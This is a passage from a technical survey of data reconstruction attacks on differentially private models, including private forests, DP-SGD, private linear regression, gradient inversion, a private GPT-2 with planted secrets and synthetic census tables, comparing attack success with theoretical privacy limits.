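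Hayes and colleagues trained models on MNIST for 100 steps, keeping ε = 4 and δ = 10⁻⁵ while varying $q$. The attacker had ten candidates for the missing image. At $q = 0.01$, the limit on the attacker's success was about 20%, and the attack reached about 15%. At $q = 0.99$, the limit was about 35%, and the attack reached 32%. As with private forests that have different numbers of trees, models with the same ε can leak different amounts.

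This can happen because ε, at such a small δ, depends mainly on the rare training runs that give strong evidence about a record, while the attacker's average success depends on ordinary runs. At $q = 0.01$, a given record misses all 100 batches in about 37% of runs, and the result then contains nothing about it. A developer who wants to limit reconstruction should therefore calculate the limit from the noise level, sampling rate and number of steps.

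Hayes and colleagues suspect that records with short gradients are also safer than the limit suggests. The calculation assumes that clipping shortens every gradient to length $C$, but a record that the model already fits well may have a gradient shorter than $C$. In one MNIST test, the average gradient length fell from 0.9$C$ at ε = 1 to 0.5$C$ at ε = 40, and the attack's success fell further below the limit.

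### A threshold at the size of the record

The bounds from Balle and colleagues rule out reconstruction when the privacy budget is far below the record's number of dimensions, but they leave open whether attacks work above that threshold. For private linear regression, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) prove in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* that reconstruction is impossible well below the threshold, and they give an attack that succeeds well above it.

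They measure the budget with zero-concentrated differential privacy (zCDP), a definition due to Bun and Steinke that suits Gaussian noise. It uses the Rényi divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$D_\alpha(P \,\|\, Q) = \frac{1}{\alpha - 1} \ln \int \left(\frac{dP}{dQ}\right)^{\alpha} dQ.$$

The higher the order $\alpha$, the more weight goes to outputs that are much likelier under $P$ than under $Q$. A procedure $M$ satisfies $\rho$-zCDP if, for every two tables $D$ and $D'$ that differ by swapping one record and for every $\alpha > 1$,

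$$D_\alpha(M(D) \,\|\, M(D')) \le \rho\alpha.$$

Adding Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ to a quantity of sensitivity $\Delta$ gives a budget of $\rho = \Delta^2/(2\sigma^2)$. If the clinic publishes its number of smokers with $\sigma = 1$, then $\rho = 0.5$. A $\rho$ of about 1.05 implies ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵, so a $\rho$ near 1 is ordinary.

The impossibility proof compares two amounts of information. As $\alpha$ approaches 1, the divergence becomes the relative entropy used earlier for forests, and the definition then implies that the model carries at most $\rho$ nats about any one record (a nat is about 1.44 bits). Describing a record accurately also takes a minimum amount of information. For a record $x$ of $d$ numbers, a description with an average squared error of $E$ takes at least

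$$h(x) - \frac{d}{2}\ln\!\left(\frac{2\pi e E}{d}\right) \text{ nats.}$$

Here $h(x)$ is the differential entropy, which measures how uncertain the attacker is before seeing the model. An accurate reconstruction would need more information than the model carries. If the missing record is independent of the known ones, then for any $\rho$-zCDP procedure and any attack,

$$\text{relative error} \ge \frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\left(\frac{2}{d}\,(h(x') - \rho)\right).$$

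The relative error is the average squared error divided by the record's average squared length. The vector $x'$ is the record rescaled so that its average squared length is $d$. Guessing all zeros gives a relative error of 1.

The formula simplifies when the record's entries are independent standard normal variables. The entropy $h(x')$ is then $\frac{d}{2}\ln(2\pi e)$, which cancels the factor in front, and the relative error is at least $e^{-2\rho/d}$. The table gives this bound for $d = 3{,}072$, the number of values in a CIFAR-10 image. The second column gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁵, using the standard conversion from ρ.

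| $\rho$ | Equivalent ε, roughly | Smallest possible relative error |
|---|---|---|
| 307 ($d/10$) | 430 | 82% |
| 1,536 ($d/2$) | 1,800 | 37% |
| 3,072 ($d$) | 3,400 | 14% |
| 6,144 ($2d$) | 6,700 | 2% |

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues analyse an attack on a linear regression whose developer adds Gaussian noise once, to the finished weights. The training loss limits each record's influence on the weights, and a regularisation term keeps the weights small. The attack is a noisy version of balancing the errors in the clinic's logistic regression. The attacker multiplies each known record by its prediction error, limited as in training, and adds the results to the regularisation term. Without noise, this sum would be the missing record multiplied by an unknown number. With noise, it still lies roughly along the same line as the record, so the attacker rescales it to the usual length of a record.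 The result may be the record's negative, but the attacker can check both versions.

At a fixed $\rho$, a larger training set gives no extra protection. With twice as many records, each one moves the weights about half as far, so the developer adds half the noise. But the attacker's sum also includes twice as many records, which magnifies the noise twice as much.

Cairney-Leeming and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the attack's relative error is at most a constant times $d/\rho$. The result requires at least on the order of $d$ training records and reasonable regularisation and clipping. At $\rho = 100d$ the error is therefore on the order of 1%, while at $\rho = d/10$ no attack on the bell-curve record can get its error below 82%. The change from failure to success is sharp only when budgets are compared by factors of ten.

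Experiments on photographs of elephants and pandas used 2,160 training images, shrunk to sizes between 12 and 12,288 numbers, with $\rho$ from 1 to 100,000. At every size, the attack began to succeed when $\rho$ was close to $d$, and the error curves for different sizes nearly coincided when plotted against $\rho/d$. Each setting covered only six target images. The developer also used the data to choose settings without counting the privacy loss, which is acceptable for testing the threshold but not for a real release.

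The threshold roughly agrees with the DP-SGD experiments on neural networks. A $\rho$ equal to the number of pixels converts to an ε of about 1,000 for MNIST and 3,400 for CIFAR-10, and the gradient attack started working in ranges of ε that contain or border these values. The agreement is loose because the models differ and the DP-SGD attacker saw every step of training.

### When most of the pixels are predictable

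Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar, so a photograph stored as 3,072 numbers contains much less information than 3,072 independent numbers would. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues model this by assuming that all records lie in a flat subspace with $s < d$ dimensions. The threshold then drops from $d$ to $s$. The attacker has to know the subspace, but can estimate it from the known records with principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most.

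A budget that looks safe can be very unsafe when the data varies in far fewer directions than its size suggests. Suppose images made of 3,072 numbers effectively vary in only 100 directions, and $\rho$ is 300. If an evaluator uses all 3,072 numbers, the budget is about a tenth of the record's size, and the bell-curve formula gives a relative error of at least 82%. Using the 100 directions instead lowers that minimum to 0.25%.

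In tests with 8,000 training images of frogs and trucks from CIFAR-10, the attacker recovered the part of the missing image within the strongest 10 to 1,000 directions. The error again depended on $\rho/s$. With only ten directions, the error stopped falling once the budget was large enough, because ten directions can't capture everything in a photograph.

Photographs don't lie in a flat subspace, and an attacker with a good image generator knows far more about them than which directions vary most. The impossibility result still holds for such an attacker if the entropy reflects what they know, but that entropy is hard to calculate for real photographs. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues leave curved subspaces and other training methods to future work. Their threshold figures are therefore better evidence that a privacy budget is too large than that it is small enough.

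### Are large budgets enough if membership isn't secret?

Membership isn't always secret, as with pictures shared on a social network. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues describe a growing body of work in favour of privacy budgets in the tens, hundreds or more in such cases, because such budgets protect the contents of records with little loss of accuracy. They cite Stock and colleagues (2022) on language models and Ziller and colleagues (2024) on medical imaging. According to Hayes and colleagues, Stock and colleagues show that a longer secret needs less noise to protect it.

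Cairney-Leeming and colleagues summarise Cyffers (2025) as arguing that developers shouldn't reject a large privacy budget in favour of a defence with no guarantee. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* supports this, finding that differential privacy with an ε well above 1,000 can outperform informal defences even against membership inference. If the only alternative is an untested defence, ε = 100 seems the better choice.

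Whether a large privacy budget is enough to keep a record's contents private depends on what in the record is sensitive. The limit on information applies only to the total and doesn't determine which facts leak. A model with $\rho = 300$ may carry up to 433 bits about one photograph, which is far too little to rebuild the picture. The same number of bits is more than enough to encode every diagnosis on a medical chart.

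Hayes and colleagues give the example of a photograph of a car whose number plate has four digits. An attacker who knows the rest of the picture has only 10,000 possibilities to choose from. By the paper's formula, the attacker could guess the plate at most about 4% of the time at ε = 10. At ε = 100 the formula allows near certainty, although the same ε would stop the gradient attack from recovering the whole photograph. An actual attack might do much worse than the formula allows, because two pictures that differ only in four digits may have nearly identical gradients. But ε doesn't guarantee that it will do worse, so the developer would be relying on an assumption.

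Medical images raise the same difficulty. Patients may not mind people knowing that a hospital scanned them, and a large budget may well prevent an attacker from recreating the scan. But whether the scan shows a tumour is a single yes/no answer, which the odds formula leaves almost unprotected at ε = 10. The argument for large budgets also doesn't apply to a table like the clinic's, because its records are so short.

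### Protecting only against nearby swaps

Developers can also reduce the noise by narrowing the guarantee instead of raising ε. Ordinary differential privacy has to hide the swap of any record for any other, however different, but an attacker who knows that Anna's record is one of a few similar candidates only needs to tell those apart. *Ball Differential Privacy* (Margaryan and Gupta, 2026) therefore keeps the usual inequality with ε and δ, but applies it only to pairs of tables in which the swapped records are within a distance $r$ of each other and have the same label.

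They apply this to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a public model produces from a text or an image so that similar items get similar numbers. The private part is a simple classifier on top, and the simplest version stores one average embedding per class, pulled slightly towards zero. Without noise, an informed attacker can recover the missing embedding by scaling up the stored average and subtracting the known embeddings in the class, much as outsiders worked out Rick's salary from two averages.

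For this classifier, swapping one of $n$ records for another at distance $r$ moves the stored averages by at most $2r/(2+\lambda n)$, where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the averages are pulled towards zero. This sensitivity is proportional to $r$, so a developer who halves $r$ can halve the noise. If $r$ covers the largest possible distance between two embeddings, the definition is the same as ordinary differential privacy for records with the same label.

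Margaryan and Gupta tested the method on seven datasets at ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁶. They based the radius on either the median or the 95th percentile of the distances between records with the same label. The table shows test accuracy on four of the datasets.

| Dataset | Median radius | 95th-percentile radius | Ordinary differential privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 86.2% | 86.1% | 85.6% |
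| BANKING77 (bank customers' questions) | 63.6% | 52.2% | 27.1% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 73.7% | 73.4% | 66.5% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 62.1% | 60.7% | 56.3% |

The gains at the median radius ranged from 0.6 percentage points on AG News to 36.5 on BANKING77. The simple classifier did badly on several datasets with or without the smaller radius, so these figures compare the effects of different amounts of noise and are weak evidence of what a good private model could achieve.

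Less noise also helped the attacker. Margaryan and Gupta ran the best possible attack for choosing among ten candidates with the same label, making 400 attempts for each dataset and method. At ε = 8 on CIFAR-10, the attack picked the right candidate 37% of the time against a model with the 80th-percentile radius and 28% against one with ordinary differential privacy. The guarantee allows up to 60%, and random guessing would succeed 10% of the time. At ε = 2 the two rates were 16% and 14%, a difference within the margin of error.

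Protection weakens gradually for swaps beyond the radius. With Gaussian noise, the effective ε grows roughly in proportion to the distance, so a model with ε = 2 inside the radius has an ε of about 8 for a swap 3.4 times as far. The method's strengths and weaknesses are therefore the opposite of those of a large budget. Changing four digits of a number plate may barely move a photograph's embedding, in which case the swap falls inside the radius and gets the full protection. Two very different photographs may be far enough apart for an attacker to tell which one the developer used.

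Choosing the radius is difficult. It has to be public, and if the developer calculates it from private records, that calculation needs its own privacy protection. The distance also comes from an embedding model that doesn't account for what patients consider sensitive. Suppose a hospital trains such a classifier on doctors' letters, with a radius that covers letters on similar subjects. An attacker may learn that Anna's letter was about diabetes without being able to tell which of ten letters about diabetes was hers.

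## What has been recovered from private neural networks, language models and synthetic data?

Nobody seems to have published an attack that recovers the whole training set of a neural network trained with DP-SGD. Recent theory, such as the limits on DP-SGD in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features* (2026), still assumes an informed attacker.

Researchers have also tried to recover several unknown records at once from the noisy gradient of one small batch, a private language model with planted secrets, and tables of noisy counts or synthetic data. In each case the attacker either faced very little noise or already knew part of every record.

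### Why noise undermines the attack on a network's weights

Haim and colleagues recovered images from networks trained without noise by searching for inputs whose gradients add up to the finished weights. According to Refael and colleagues, the theory behind that equation covers networks trained by following the gradient exactly to a training loss below $1/n$ on $n$ examples, after which the direction of the weights settles. DP-SGD disrupts this because clipping changes how much each example moves the weights, and the noise moves them in random directions unrelated to the training examples. This is an inference from the theory, since nobody seems to have run the attack on a private network, but a rough calculation supports it.

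Haim and colleagues trained for a million passes over 500 images. Suppose a developer did the same with DP-SGD, taking one step per pass, and wanted ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁵ under add/remove accounting. The noise added to each weight at every step would need a standard deviation of about 690 times the clipping length $C$. Over the whole run, noise alone would move the 4.1 million weights of the CIFAR-10 network a distance of about 1.4 billion $C$, times the learning rate. The 500 clipped gradients could move them at most 0.5 billion $C$, times the learning rate, even if they all pointed the same way throughout. A sensible developer would train for far fewer steps, and the weights would then probably stop well short of the pattern that the attack relies on.

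According to *ImpMIA* (2025), even without noise, attacks of this kind work only on simple models, mostly fully connected networks, trained on up to a few thousand examples.

Linear models have a different problem, because they give the attacker too few equations to recover several missing records. With one record missing, the balance equations of a regression leave a remainder that is a multiple of that record, which lets the informed attacker find it. If both Anna's and Ben's records are missing, the remainder is Anna's record times her prediction error plus Ben's record times his. For records of $d$ numbers, the attacker has $d$ equations but doesn't know the $2d$ values in the records or the two errors. Cairney-Leeming and colleagues therefore suspect that an attack on several unknown records would need a different kind of model, with enough capacity to hold them all.

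In *Training Data Reconstruction*, Runkel, Gandikota and colleagues (2024) tested searches for training images on linear networks and networks with one hidden layer. The results depended heavily on the random images from which the searches started. Some searches ended at images that looked like real training photographs but weren't in the training set, and the attacker had no way to tell these from actual training images.

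### Recovering a batch from a noisy gradient

An attacker who sees a gradient during training can recover data much more easily. In federated learning, for example, several hospitals might each compute a gradient on their own records and send it to a central server. If a hospital has only 20 scans and uses all of them in every step, an attacker who recovers the batch has recovered the hospital's entire training set.

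The usual way to recover a single record is to start from random noise and adjust it until its gradient matches the one shared during training. In *Unlocking Accuracy and Fairness in Differentially Private Image Classification* (2023), this method recovered a chest X-ray from an ordinary gradient but not from a DP-SGD gradient. The attack used the first training step because earlier work had found that gradients near the start of training are easier to invert.

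Dimitrov and colleagues (2024), in *SPEAR*, found an exact method for batches, which works on a fully connected layer with ReLU activations. The gradient of the layer's weights is the product of two matrices, $G = AX^{\top}$. The columns of $X$ are the images in the batch, and each column of $A$ describes how one image's loss responds to the layer's neurons. ReLU switches neurons off, so about half of the entries of $A$ are zero. The attacker

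1. splits $G$ into any two matrices of the right size,
2. searches for a way of recombining the columns of the left matrix that makes about half of its entries zero,
3. applies the reverse operation to the right matrix, which turns it into the images.

The second step works because generally only the true $A$ has that many zeros. The original search takes exponentially longer as the batch grows and is already impractical at 24 images. *SPEAR++* (2025) replaces it with a faster search from signal processing. On an unprotected network with three hidden layers of 4,000 neurons each, it recovered all 100 test batches of 150 CIFAR-10 photographs almost perfectly. With 210 photographs per batch, it did so for only 7% of batches.

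Both attacks also worked on clipped and noisy gradients. Dimitrov and colleagues recovered batches of 20 images with noise of up to 10⁻⁴ per gradient entry and a clipping length between 1 and 2. Clipping made no difference because it only rescales each image's column of $A$ and leaves the zeros in place. *SPEAR++* reports similar results for batches of up to 150 images, with noise between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴.

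This is very little noise. If the developer adds it to the average gradient of 20 images, each image can move that average by 0.05 to 0.1, so noise of 10⁻⁴ uses a zCDP budget $\rho$ of at least 125,000 in a single step. Keeping that step to $\rho = 1$ would take 350 to 700 times as much noise. Adding the same noise to the sum of the gradients would make $\rho$ even larger. Each test image had 64 × 64 pixels in three colours, or 12,288 numbers, and an informed attacker on a linear model starts to succeed when $\rho$ is near that number. The test budget was at least ten times higher.

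Dimitrov and colleagues argue that enough noise to stop the attack would probably disrupt training badly. That seems right for a batch of 20. Private training usually uses much larger batches, which spread the same noise over more examples, but a hospital with 20 scans can't use batches that large.

It is less clear that larger batches protect people when no noise is added. *From Mean to Extreme* (2024) studies an attacker who knows none of the records and has no list of candidates. Such an attacker needs the network to have at least as many parameters as there are numbers in the batch. For 20 CIFAR-10 photographs that is about 61,000, and most networks have many times more. The paper therefore recommends that developers plan their defences as if each step used a single record.

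Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Data Reconstruction Attacks and Defenses*, measured how well noise prevents reconstruction and how much it harms training. They attacked an image classifier that had trained for one pass, using 50 CIFAR-10 photographs, and kept the most successful of four attacks for each defence. The table shows their results for batches of eight. A higher error means a worse reconstruction, and a classifier that guesses evenly among the ten classes has a training loss of 2.3.

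| Defence | Pixel error of the best attack | Final training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping to length 2 | 0.16 | 0.38 |
| Noise of 0.001 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Noise of 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Noise of 0.1 | 0.24 | 1.54 |
| Setting the smallest 99% of gradient entries to zero | 0.29 | 0.73 |

Liu and colleagues tested clipping and noise separately and didn't report an ε for either. Only the largest amount of noise hindered the attacker, and that much noise left the classifier barely trained. At the smaller noise levels, the most effective attack let a dishonest server alter the network before a hospital used it.

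They conclude that discarding small gradient entries is a better defence than adding noise, and that differential privacy is stricter than necessary. In their example, a simple linear model reveals only the sum of the records in a batch. This breaks differential privacy, but nobody can split the sum into separate records without knowing something about them. Attackers often do know something, and anyone who knows all but one of the records can subtract them from the sum to get the remaining one. Discarding entries defeated four particular attacks, but it isn't guaranteed to work against others.

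Better image generators may also help attackers. Yang, Yi and Wang (2024), in *Gradient-Guided Conditional Diffusion Models for Private Image Reconstruction*, use a gradient to steer a diffusion model, which produces images by gradually removing noise. They recover private images even after the developer has added a small amount of differentially private noise. But a generator can fill gaps with plausible detail, so the result may look more accurate than it is.

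### A hundred secrets in a private language model

An experiment by Swanberg and colleagues comes closest to a whole-set attack on a private language model. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with DP-SGD on 100 planted examples, then tried to recover the secret in every one. Each example paired a label with a secret that had ten possible values. Both were single tokens, the units of text that a language model reads.

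The attacker has the finished model and knows all the labels, the possible values and how common each value is. For each label, the attacker uses the model to find how likely each of the ten values is to come next, weights these probabilities by how common the values are, and picks the value with the highest score. In the terms of the clinic example, this is attribute inference on 100 people at once. The secrets total at most 332 bits.

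In one version, all ten values were equally likely. In the other two, the probabilities followed the popularity of real passwords or of names in a collection of company emails. When the values are equally likely, an attacker would guess ten secrets correctly on average, and the multi-record theorem limits the average number recovered to about 23 at ε = 1.

Swanberg and colleagues also simulated an ideal attacker to find out how much of the gap between attack and theory came from weaknesses in the attack. They wrote each secret as a row of zeros with a single one, added Gaussian noise directly to it, and made the best possible guess from the result. This imitates an attacker who sees every noisy gradient when the secrets don't interfere with one another.

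When all secrets were equally likely, the ideal attacker came very close to the theoretical limit. The attack on GPT-2 did nearly as well as the ideal attacker at ε = 1, where there is little to learn, and at ε = 100, where the noise hides very little, but it fell well short at ε = 10. Swanberg and colleagues think this is because the attack uses only the final model, which may no longer retain secrets memorized early in training. An attacker who saw the intermediate steps might do much better at ε = 10.

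Even the ideal attacker stayed below the limit with passwords and names, so the theory somewhat overstates the risk for secrets like these. The experiment otherwise favoured the attacker, because the researchers tuned the training settings for each ε and invented new tokens for the labels and secrets. Earlier work had found new tokens essential for attacking private language models, so secrets made of ordinary words would probably be harder to recover.

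The same theory explains why the most popular password needs a budget of 0.25 when 17.8 is enough for a random nine-digit code. By the odds formula, a model with a budget of ε limits the attacker's gain over a baseline of $p$, as a share of the largest possible gain, to

$$\frac{(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,p}{1+(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\,p}.$$

Keeping it below 5% requires an ε of at most $\ln(1 + 1/(19p))$. The random code has $p = 10^{-9}$, while the limits for the most popular password and the most common name correspond to baselines of about 18% and 0.5%. A little evidence from the model can turn an 18% guess into a confident one, but a one-in-a-billion guess is still almost certainly wrong after its odds improve by a factor of thousands.

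The same model therefore protects some people much better than others. At ε = 1, the share can reach 24% for the most popular password but stays far below 5% for a typical one. At ε = 10, it can reach almost 100% for the most popular passwords and names but is still negligible for any random code. Researchers often test language models by planting random codes, and a model that passes may still leak common secrets, although a stranger might well have guessed the most popular password without the model.

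Other tests cover models trained with differential privacy from the start. VaultGemma, which Google released in 2025, has a billion parameters and a guarantee of ε = 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. Google prompted it with 50-token passages from the training data to see whether it would continue with the next 50 tokens, and found no detectable memorisation. This is good evidence against word-for-word copying, but weaker evidence about short secrets, which an attacker could pick from a list without making the model recite anything. A passage that appears in many sequences also gets weaker protection than ε = 2.

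### Rebuilding columns from noisy counts

Many private methods for producing synthetic data start from tables of counts, which are also a common way to publish statistics about people. A three-way count is the number of people with a particular combination of three attributes, such as being 40, unemployed and unmarried. Swanberg and colleagues tested how much of the original data an attacker can rebuild from such counts after the publisher has added Gaussian noise.

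The experiments used two tables of 100 records each: a 16-column table modelled on the American Community Survey and a 10-column table modelled on calls to the San Francisco fire department. The records were drawn from a statistical model fitted to the real data, so the researchers could calculate exactly how well an attacker would guess from population knowledge alone. The attacker knows some of the columns for all 100 records. The attacker fills in the hidden columns with likely values, treats these as adjustable numbers, and uses gradient descent to bring the table's counts as close as possible to the published ones, then rounds each number to a valid answer.

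When only the survey table's sex column was hidden and ε = 1, the attack identified the sex of 65 out of 100 people correctly. Guessing from the other columns and population knowledge got 56 right. By the theorem, no attack should get more than 84 right in more than 5% of cases. This limit was 80 or higher for most columns, mainly because the hidden answers were fairly predictable, so the guarantee ruled out very little.

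The attack gained only nine people because of the noise. A 16-column table has 105 sets of three columns that include the hidden one, and they all share the privacy budget. At ε = 1, this adds noise of about 54 people to every count, in a table of 100. An attacker can learn something only by combining a very large number of counts.

Hiding more columns made the attack much weaker. At ε = 3, with at least three columns always known, it did no better than population knowledge once more than five columns were hidden. One reason is that the privacy budget is split among more counts. With six hidden columns in the survey table, it is split among 440 sets of three columns, and the noise on each count is twice as large as with one hidden column.

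This collapse is weak evidence that the hidden columns are safe. On the fire department data, the theoretical limit was about the same for three hidden columns as for one, but the attack was less successful with three, so a better attack may exist. The current attack was designed for exact counts. When Swanberg and colleagues ran it without noise, it rebuilt the columns they tested for all 100 people. Even then, the attacker had to know the other columns already, which the forest attack does not require.

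### Synthetic data and the NIST contest

A synthetic dataset is a table of invented people, drawn from a model fitted to real ones. Publishers hope researchers can use it in place of the original. In 2025, NIST ran a contest in which teams tried to recover real people's answers from synthetic and anonymised versions of a census table. The winners, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock, then ran a larger comparison with 14 attacks, 13 methods of producing the published table and five datasets, reported in *SoK: Reconstruction Attacks on Synthetic Tabular Data* (2026).

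Golob and colleagues assume an attacker who has the published synthetic table and a few ordinary facts about every person in the original data, such as age, sex and education, and tries to infer the rest. The simplest attacks train a standard prediction model on the synthetic rows and apply it to the real people. Golob and colleagues call this reconstruction, but it is attribute inference with many missing fields. The attacks also treat each person separately, whereas the forest attack searches for a single table that explains the whole release.

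Scores in the comparison give more weight to rare answers, so always guessing the most common answer scored only about 10 out of 100 on 10,000 census records. The table shows the scores of a random-forest attack on MST, a private method that measures noisy counts for selected groups of columns and generates new rows from them.

| Privacy budget of MST | Attack score |
|---|---|
| ε = 0.1 | 16.0 |
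| ε = 1 | 22.1 |
| ε = 10 | 24.1 |
| ε = 100 | 25.1 |
| ε = 1,000 | 25.4 |

The other five private methods levelled off in a similar way. Raising ε from 0.1 to 10 increased the average score of three attacks by 6 to 11 points, depending on the method, while raising it from 10 to 1,000 changed the score by between −1 and +3 points. Golob and colleagues explain that these methods keep only simple relationships between columns, so once the noise is small enough for the synthetic table to show those relationships clearly, a larger budget gives the attacker nothing more to use. By contrast, they cite earlier work in which membership inference attacks on MST kept improving up to ε = 1,000. They suggest that this is because membership is a single bit, which a release can keep leaking after its counts have stopped changing.

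They also tested how much of the attackers' success came from population knowledge by running the same attacks on people in the original data and on others from the same population who weren't in it. The table shows scores for guessing whether someone's income is above a cut-off when the attacker knows everything else about them, with 1,000 people in the original data. Random guessing scores 50.

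| Method | People in the original table | Other people | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressing unusual records | 92.8 | 72.8 | 20.0 |
| TabDDPM (diffusion model, no privacy guarantee) | 86.4 | 72.9 | 13.5 |
| Synthpop (no privacy guarantee) | 73.7 | 72.1 | 1.6 |
| MST, ε = 1 | 54.9 | 54.7 | 0.2 |
| MST, ε = 1,000 | 59.9 | 58.9 | 1.0 |
| PrivateGSD, ε = 1 | 56.5 | 54.4 | 2.1 |

Nearly all of the success against the private methods came from knowledge of the general population, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Synthpop and TabDDPM reveal the same amount about people outside the training data, but TabDDPM reveals far more about people in it. Suppression does worst because it publishes the remaining records unchanged, so an attacker can look people up.

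TabDDPM also leaks data mainly about unusual people. On the larger census table, the attack scored 3.4 times as high on the 10% of people with the most unusual known attributes as on everyone else. Against MST at ε = 1, the two groups were equally exposed. In the private forests, by contrast, common rows were the easiest to recover.

These results don't justify using ε = 1,000. A budget that large guarantees almost nothing, and a method such as randomised response would publish the true answers at that setting. The synthetic tables resisted the attacks because these six methods are limited in what they can represent, and a more flexible generator might use the same budget to memorise individual people. An average over 1,000 people can also hide a few who are badly exposed, as Golob and colleagues acknowledge. They didn't test generators trained with DP-SGD or private language models that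 write tables, which are the kinds of model most likely to have enough capacity to store whole records.

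## What must the attacker know about the data and see of the model?

Most attacks on private models start from a good deal of information. The table compares what the main ones need.

| Attack | Recovers | Records the attacker already has | Size of the training set | Knowledge of the population | What the attacker sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | one person's membership | that person's whole record | not needed | none | one answer from the model and its average training loss |
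| LiRA | one person's membership | that person's whole record | helps in imitating the model | a large sample | the model's answers |
| Filling in a missing attribute | one answer | the rest of that person's record | not needed | how common each value is | the model's answers |
| Linear program on counts | one column for everybody | every other column | follows from the known columns | none | answers to counting questions |
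| DRAFT on an ordinary forest | the whole table | none | the exact counts add up to it | possible values of each attribute | all splits and exact counts |
| Attack on a private forest | the whole table | none | helpful | possible values of each attribute | all splits, noisy counts and ε |
| Search for inputs that explain a network's weights | examples on the margin | none | an upper limit | range of valid pixel values | the finished weights |
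| Reconstructor network | one record | all the others | follows from the known records | thousands of similar images | the starting and finished weights |
| Gradient attack on DP-SGD | one record | all the others | follows from the known records | pixel range or a list of candidates | every noisy gradient |

The attacks that start without any records all need the model's full parameters. The attacker needs to know little about the population, for example that smoking is a yes/no question but not how many people smoke.

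### Estimating the size of the table

Each tree in the clinic's forest sorts all 100 patients into its leaves, so exact leaf counts add up to 100. In a private tree of depth 5 the total also includes 64 separate doses of noise. With ten trees and ε = 5, the noise on one tree's total has a standard deviation of about 23 patients. Gorgé and colleagues average the totals over all the trees and put a 95% confidence interval around the average $N^*$:

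$$N^* \pm t_{95}\,\frac{\sqrt{2LK}}{\varepsilon_v\sqrt{T}}.$$

Here $T$ is the number of trees, $L$ the number of leaves per tree, $K$ the number of classes, $\varepsilon_v = \varepsilon/T$ the budget of each tree, and $t_{95}$ a factor of about 2.3 for ten trees. The margin in this example is 16 patients, so if the average total is 104, the attacker concludes that the table has between 88 and 120 rows. At ε = 1 the margin grows to 81 patients, and the same average would give a range of 23 to 185 rows.

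The solver then gets as many blank rows as the upper limit and chooses how many to use. A guess with the wrong number of rows can't be paired one-to-one with the real patients, so the evaluators randomly drop surplus rows or duplicate existing ones before scoring it. The table shows the reconstruction error for forests of ten depth-5 trees when the attacker knows the training set's size and when they don't.

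| ε | COMPAS, size known | COMPAS, unknown | Adult, size known | Adult, unknown | Credit, size known | Credit, unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 16% | 20% | 21% | 24% | 26% |
| 5 | 6% | 20% | 12% | 28% | 16% | 27% |
| 10 | 5% | 10% | 10% | 17% | 14% | 17% |
| 30 | 3% | 5% | 9% | 11% | 12% | 12% |
| Random guessing | 21% | | 25% | | 26% | |

At ε = 5, an attacker who doesn't know the size of the training set does about as badly as random guessing on all three datasets, although Gorgé and colleagues call the errors with and without this knowledge comparable. Their description fits forests of five trees better, where not knowing the size raises the error at ε = 5 only from 7% to 9% on COMPAS and from 16% to 17% on the credit data, and leaves it at 14% on Adult.

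When the size is unknown, the errors are also higher at ε = 5 than at ε = 1. The lower noise at ε = 5 gives the attacker more information, so the most likely cause is the search, which has more unknowns but the same two-hour limit. A longer search might close much of the gap.

An attacker may well know the size of the training set, because developers often publish it. But these forests have an add/remove guarantee, which is meant to hide the exact number of patients. Someone who knows 99 of the patients and the exact total of 100 can tell that one more person is in the table, and the guarantee doesn't cover that disclosure. A replace-one guarantee compares two tables of the same size, so the clinic can publish that size without weakening the guarantee.

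### Larger tables

Gorgé and colleagues found that reconstruction error fell as the private forests' training sets grew, even though a larger table has more to recover. With ten depth-5 trees at ε = 5, going from 100 records to 500 reduced the error from 15.2% to 11.2% on the credit data and from 12.3% to 8.5% on Adult. On COMPAS, the error fell from 5.7% at 100 records to 3.9% at 300, then levelled off. Each run had ten hours and 32 processor threads.

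The noise on each count averages 2 patients whatever the size of the table, while the average count rises from 1.6 with 100 patients to 7.8 with 500. The counts therefore make it much clearer which combinations of answers are common. The forest's accuracy on new people also rises, from 53% with 25 COMPAS records to 65% with 500.

The lower error on larger tables doesn't mean that each person is more exposed. Anna still adds 1 to one count per tree, and she now shares each leaf with more of the other patients. If the records are independent and the attacker already knows the population, the forest reveals at most about 1.5 bits about each patient at this setting, however many patients there are. The lower error therefore probably comes largely from learning about the population. Some of it comes from the scoring, which is more lenient on larger tables. Running the fresh-sample test on the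 larger tables would help separate these effects, but the published results for those tables cover only reconstruction error and accuracy.

The search gets harder with more records because each row adds unknowns. On the credit data, the solver has to fill in 22 answers per row and place the row in one of 64 leaf-and-class combinations in each of ten trees. It represents these placements with 640 yes/no variables per row, which makes 64,000 at 100 records and 320,000 at 500. Each row also adds constraints that help the solver rule out bad tables, but it still needed roughly ten times as long to reach its final error at 500 credit records as at 100.

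The full credit dataset has 29,986 records, Adult has 48,842 and COMPAS has 7,206, so 500 records are between 1% and 7% of each dataset. If the time kept growing tenfold for every fivefold increase in records, the full credit dataset would take about 350 times as long as 500 records. Ferry and colleagues used at most 1,500 records, even for forests without noise.

Besides computing time, the size of the forest limits the attack. The full credit table contains about 660,000 values, while ten depth-5 trees store 640 counts. Each count fits in 15 bits, so the forest can hold at most about 9,600 bits of information about the table, even without noise. That is almost certainly too little to determine every row, even though the rows have no order and many are alike. A developer with 30,000 records would probably train a larger forest, and these experiments don't show how well the attack would work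 on one.

### Knowing some of the columns

When Ferry and colleagues gave the attacker some columns of a non-private forest's training data, its guesses for the other columns improved. Gorgé and colleagues repeated this with private forests of ten depth-5 trees at ε = 5. For all 100 people, they revealed a random selection of the original attributes, from none to all but one. The error on the remaining attributes didn't fall on any of the three datasets, and it rose slightly as the attacker knew more.

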